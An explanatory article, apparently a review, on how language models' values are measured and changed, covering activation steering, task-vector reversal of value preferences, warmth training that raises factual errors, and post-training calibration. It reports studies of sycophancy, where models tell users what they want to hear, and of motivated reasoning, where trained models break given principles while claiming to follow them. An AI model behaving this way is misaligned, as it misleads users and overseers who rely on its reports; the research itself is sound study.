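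The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. When the researchers used statements' positions on their ladders to predict choices they had held back, they ranked a pair of opposite choices correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the positions. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences among randomly chosen outcomes, which usually differ a lot in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. Models therefore seem to have broad preferences and to make many small errors in applying them. A developer can aim to change such a preference but shouldn't judge the result by a few questions, especially on contested subjects. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom.

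Preferences also vary with the setting. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models and found that answers varied around a fairly steady centre. Pressure from social norms or a hierarchy shifted many of the measured values, but it shifted concern for others much less. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools. The same model often ranked the values differently in the two formats, and changing the software that ran the agent also changed the ranking. A correction that works in a chat therefore needs a separate test in any agent built on the model.

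### Ways of changing a value

The easiest method is to state the desired priority in the prompt. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) tried this in *Geometry of Values*, giving GPT-5 mini dilemmas between honesty and justice. In English, the model chose the honest option 56.8% of the time without instructions and 85.8% when told always to value honesty over justice. In Hindi, the same instruction lowered the figure from 64.5% to 61.8%.

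Preference fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on examples of the choices it should make. Mazeika and colleagues used it to replace a model's political preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens whose profiles came from US census data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match how the assembly divided on each question, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

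When open-ended questions required the model to name its own choice, it picked its highest-utility option 30% of the time after training, down from 36.6%, so the new preferences guided its free choices slightly less than the old ones had. These results cover only preferences and choices, so they don't show whether the model's factual beliefs about the policies also changed. A model could come to favour a carbon tax because it cares more about the climate or because it now expects the tax to cost less.

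*Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A researcher records the activity on examples that express a value and on matching examples that express its opposite, then takes the difference between the two averages, $d$. Adding a multiple of it to the activity $h$ at some layer gives

$$h' = h + c\,d$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding $d$.

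The difference $d$ may include more than the intended value. Suppose a probe reads a belief by taking the dot product of the model's activity with a list of numbers $b$. Steering at strength $c$ changes the probe's output by $c\,(b \cdot d)$, which is zero only if $b$ and $d$ are at right angles. If $d$ is (2, 1) and $b$ is (0, 1), steering at half strength raises the output by 0.5. The researcher could remove the overlap and add (2, 0) instead, which leaves this probe's output unchanged. But the model may store related beliefs in directions that nobody has probed. A single direction can affect answers on many subjects, as did the pattern that OpenAI's researchers linked to morally bad characters.

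### Reversing a learned preference

A *task vector* is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Researchers can add it to a model, scale it or subtract it. Agarwal and Choudhury tested whether subtracting a task vector could reverse one of a model's values.

They used 12,000 dilemmas, each with two options and a conflict between two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy). In one, a teenager learns that a struggling younger sibling has been lying about homework, and must either tell their parents or keep the secret. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and another model checked them and proposed changes to about a third. The researchers also translated them into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

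Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 mostly chose whichever option came first. Afterward, they followed the intended priority at least 98% of the time on new dilemmas of the same kind and more than 90% of the time on 60 dilemmas written by people.

Subtracting the whole task vector produced garbage. Fine-tuning had taught the model both to answer in the required format and to prefer one value, so subtracting everything reversed both lessons. To separate them, Agarwal and Choudhury took two models that they had trained to have opposite preferences on a different value conflict. Averaging these two task vectors should cancel the preferences and leave mostly what the models had learned about answering, $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. They then removed this part from the original task vector $\Delta_1$:

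$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \Delta_1 - \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_{\text{instr}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{instr}} \rVert^2}\,\Delta_{\text{instr}}$$

The new model keeps the first part and reverses the second:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, and a search on separate dilemmas chooses the strengths $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

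For example, a model might have three weights. The first controls the answer format, the second controls the preference for honesty over justice, and the third controls the preference for justice over autonomy. Training the model to prefer honesty to justice changes the weights by (3, 1, 0). Training one copy to prefer justice to autonomy and another to prefer autonomy to justice changes them by (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), which average to (2, 0, 0). Removing that direction from (3, 1, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0). Adding (2, 0, 0) to the original weights and subtracting (0, 1, 0), both at strength 1, changes them by (2, −1, 0), so the new model answers in the right format and prefers justice to honesty.

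The method worked well on the larger model. It reached at least 97% of the accuracy of a model fine-tuned directly for the reversed preference, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, where it reached about 85%. On the smaller model, it reached at least 93% for one conflict and at least 80% for the other two. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If direct fine-tuning gives 98% accuracy, 80% of that is about 78%, only three fifths of the way from guessing to the fine-tuned result.

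A model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also rank honesty above autonomy, but adding the vectors for the first two preferences gave almost random choices between honesty and autonomy. The two vectors were nearly at right angles. If each had raised one value and lowered another in a shared ranking, we would not expect a right angle. For example, with one number each for honesty, justice and autonomy, the two preferences would be (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), which are 120° apart and add up to (1, 0, −1), honesty over autonomy. The models may instead have learned a separate rule for each conflict, but the angles alone are weak evidence for this because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

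The method separates a preference from skill at following instructions, but the preference may still contain beliefs. A model that now tells the parents could care more about honesty, or it could expect that telling them will help the sibling more. Stating the consequences in the dilemma, as in the test with the parcels, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

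Better evidence about facts comes from training meant to change only a model's manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

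The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. When users also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

Any fine-tuning might have caused this, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

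These results and the effect of the user's mood make it unlikely that the warm models had simply forgotten the facts. The gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user said they were sad. A user's sadness is no evidence about geography or medicine, so it shouldn't affect what a model believes about either. Two models that hadn't been trained to be warm also made more errors when the system prompt asked them to be warm, though less consistently, and a prompt doesn't alter the knowledge in the weights.

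We can see how a preference for warmth could produce errors while leaving knowledge alone. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 80% of the time. Only 20% of its correct answers are warm, but 50% of its wrong ones are, because people often comfort each other with things that aren't true. Training then makes every warm answer 10 times as likely relative to a cold one:

| Answer | Before | Relative weight after training | After |
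|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 10) = 2.24 | 67% |
| Wrong | 20% | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.10 | 33% |

The error rate rises from 20% to 33%, although the training did not reward falsehood. Among warm answers alone, the correct one is still 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one. A researcher could check for this by writing a true and a false answer in equally warm words and comparing the ratio of their probabilities under the model before and after training. If the ratio is the same, the training has changed which answers the model tends to give but not its information about which is true. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on rewritten examples rather than with a reward, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

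### Confidence after preference training

Preference training can also change how confident a model appears to be. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

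It is tempting to conclude that the training damaged the model's beliefs, but rewarding correct answers can have this effect by itself. Consider many questions on which a model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and is right about those odds. Training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. With a penalty of strength $\beta = 0.2$ for departing from the reference model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by

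$$e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.2} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

The odds rise from 7 : 3 to about 17 : 1, so the model now gives its top answer a probability of about 95%, though that answer is still right 70% of the time. The model's evidence hasn't changed, but its output probabilities now serve to earn reward and no longer measure its confidence. Someone who knew the reward and $\beta$ could calculate the original 70% from them.

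Earlier work suggests that something similar is possible in practice. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a model trained on human preferences looked badly overconfident, but dividing all its scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this. One number couldn't have restored the right probabilities if training had scrambled the model's information about which answers were likely.

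### A changed belief or a changed report

Suppose a model gave a diet a 30% chance of working before it was trained to please its users, and gives it a 70% chance afterward. Its belief may have changed, or it may still believe 30% and be telling an enthusiastic user what they want to hear. Changing how much accuracy matters could show which of these happened.

Let $p$ be the model's belief and $r$ its report. Under the squared penalty described earlier, its expected loss from an inaccurate report is $(r-p)^2$ plus a constant. If accuracy has a weight of $k$ and each unit of optimism earns $\lambda$ in approval, the best report minimises

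$$k\,(r-p)^2 - \lambda r, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = p + \frac{\lambda}{2k}$$

A flatterer with $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ reports 0.7 when $k = 1$, and a model that believes 0.7 and gives no weight to approval reports the same. If the weight on accuracy rises to $k = 4$, the flatterer reports 0.4 and the sincere model still reports 0.7. We can recover the flatterer's belief from its two reports, since $(4 \times 0.4 - 0.7)/3 = 0.3$.

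A researcher might tell a language model that a doctor will check its answer, or that the user wants the truth even if it is unwelcome. This test assumes that the model responds to the stated stakes as intended. The prompt could also improve the answer by making the model think more carefully, so the researcher should give the same prompt to the model from before the training. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of sad and neutral users is a rough version of this test, since it changes the social pressure but not the question.

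A probe for truth can also help show whether the training changed the model's belief or only its report. If only the report changed, the probe should still classify the original fact as true while the model denies it. If the probe's classification changes too, the belief has probably changed. However, the training may alter the activity that the probe relies on, and Slocum and colleagues' experience suggests that a probe can pick up the style of the training text. A researcher would need to check that the probe still works on facts unrelated to the trained value.

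Asking the model to reason aloud may not help, because training can distort the reasoning too. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B preferences such as for safe options over risky ones or for immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. In a separate run, they trained it to comply with harmful requests. They then gave each model written principles that required the opposite of what it had been trained to do, and asked it to reason through them before answering.

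As training went on, the models followed the principles less and more often generated arguments that they were following them. One model was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it chose an immediate reward and gave the reason "I may not even need it in a year". A model trained to prefer safe options and one trained to prefer risky options each generated reasons for its own preference. Both had started with the same knowledge, so their opposite training explains their conclusions better than their knowledge of the options does.

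Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning* and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could faithfully write down reasoning that its preferences have already distorted. In that case, the model would have come to believe its remark about not needing the reward in a year, at least for the moment. If the reasoning was unfaithful, the remark may have been only an excuse.

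Their measurements can't show which it was. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5, and its rating was within one point of a human's on 46 of 50 examples. But both judges saw only the text, so they could tell that an argument was strained but not whether the model believed it. It would help to ask the model separately, when it has no choice to make, how likely people are to need such a reward a year later. If training changed the belief, the estimate should be lower than the original model's. If the estimate is unchanged, the argument produced the belief only temporarily, if at all.

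Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one fairly small model. When they told the models to follow the principles without first asking them what they thought the right answer was, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined during training.

### When knowledge survives

Fine-tuning with a reward ought to protect a model's knowledge because, in the ideal case, it changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers only if their rewards differ. If the reward depends only on politeness, for example, the ratio between a true answer and an equally polite false one stays the same.

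*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* uses the same mathematics to transfer fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. Mitchell and colleagues found that pretraining mostly affected accuracy and fine-tuning mostly affected helpfulness. They could also adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model was running, by mixing the changes from two small models. The large model's own weights stay the same, so its developer can always remove the adjustment and recover the original probabilities.

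But keeping the original weights doesn't guarantee that the combined model gives true answers. In the warm model example, the ratio between the probabilities of equally warm answers never changed, yet the error rate rose by 13 points. Limiting a change to certain weights doesn't guarantee true answers either. Agarwal and Choudhury changed only some of the model's attention matrices, but *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found that attention also helps models retrieve facts.

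Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models are stronger evidence, because the researchers tested facts directly. Training changed how the models spoke to people but left them about as accurate as before, or more so. However, a model can adopt a cold style without changing what it values. Zhang and colleagues address values more directly, claiming that choosing the weakest method that works for each value, from a prompt to further training, can shift a model's values without reducing its general capabilities.

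A test of general capability can miss changes in a model's beliefs. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern farm animals, and someone trains a model to care more about animal welfare. If the model then gets all 20 wrong, having got them all right before, its score falls by only 2 percentage points. Howe and Carroll's results give most reason to expect errors on these questions, because a model with a new preference may adopt false beliefs that support it, such as that vegan diets cure diseases or that farms are crueller than they are. A developer would learn more from two short tests, one on facts that someone might use to defend the new value and one on facts that count against it. Errors that favour the value on both tests would suggest that the training had changed the model's beliefs as well as its values.
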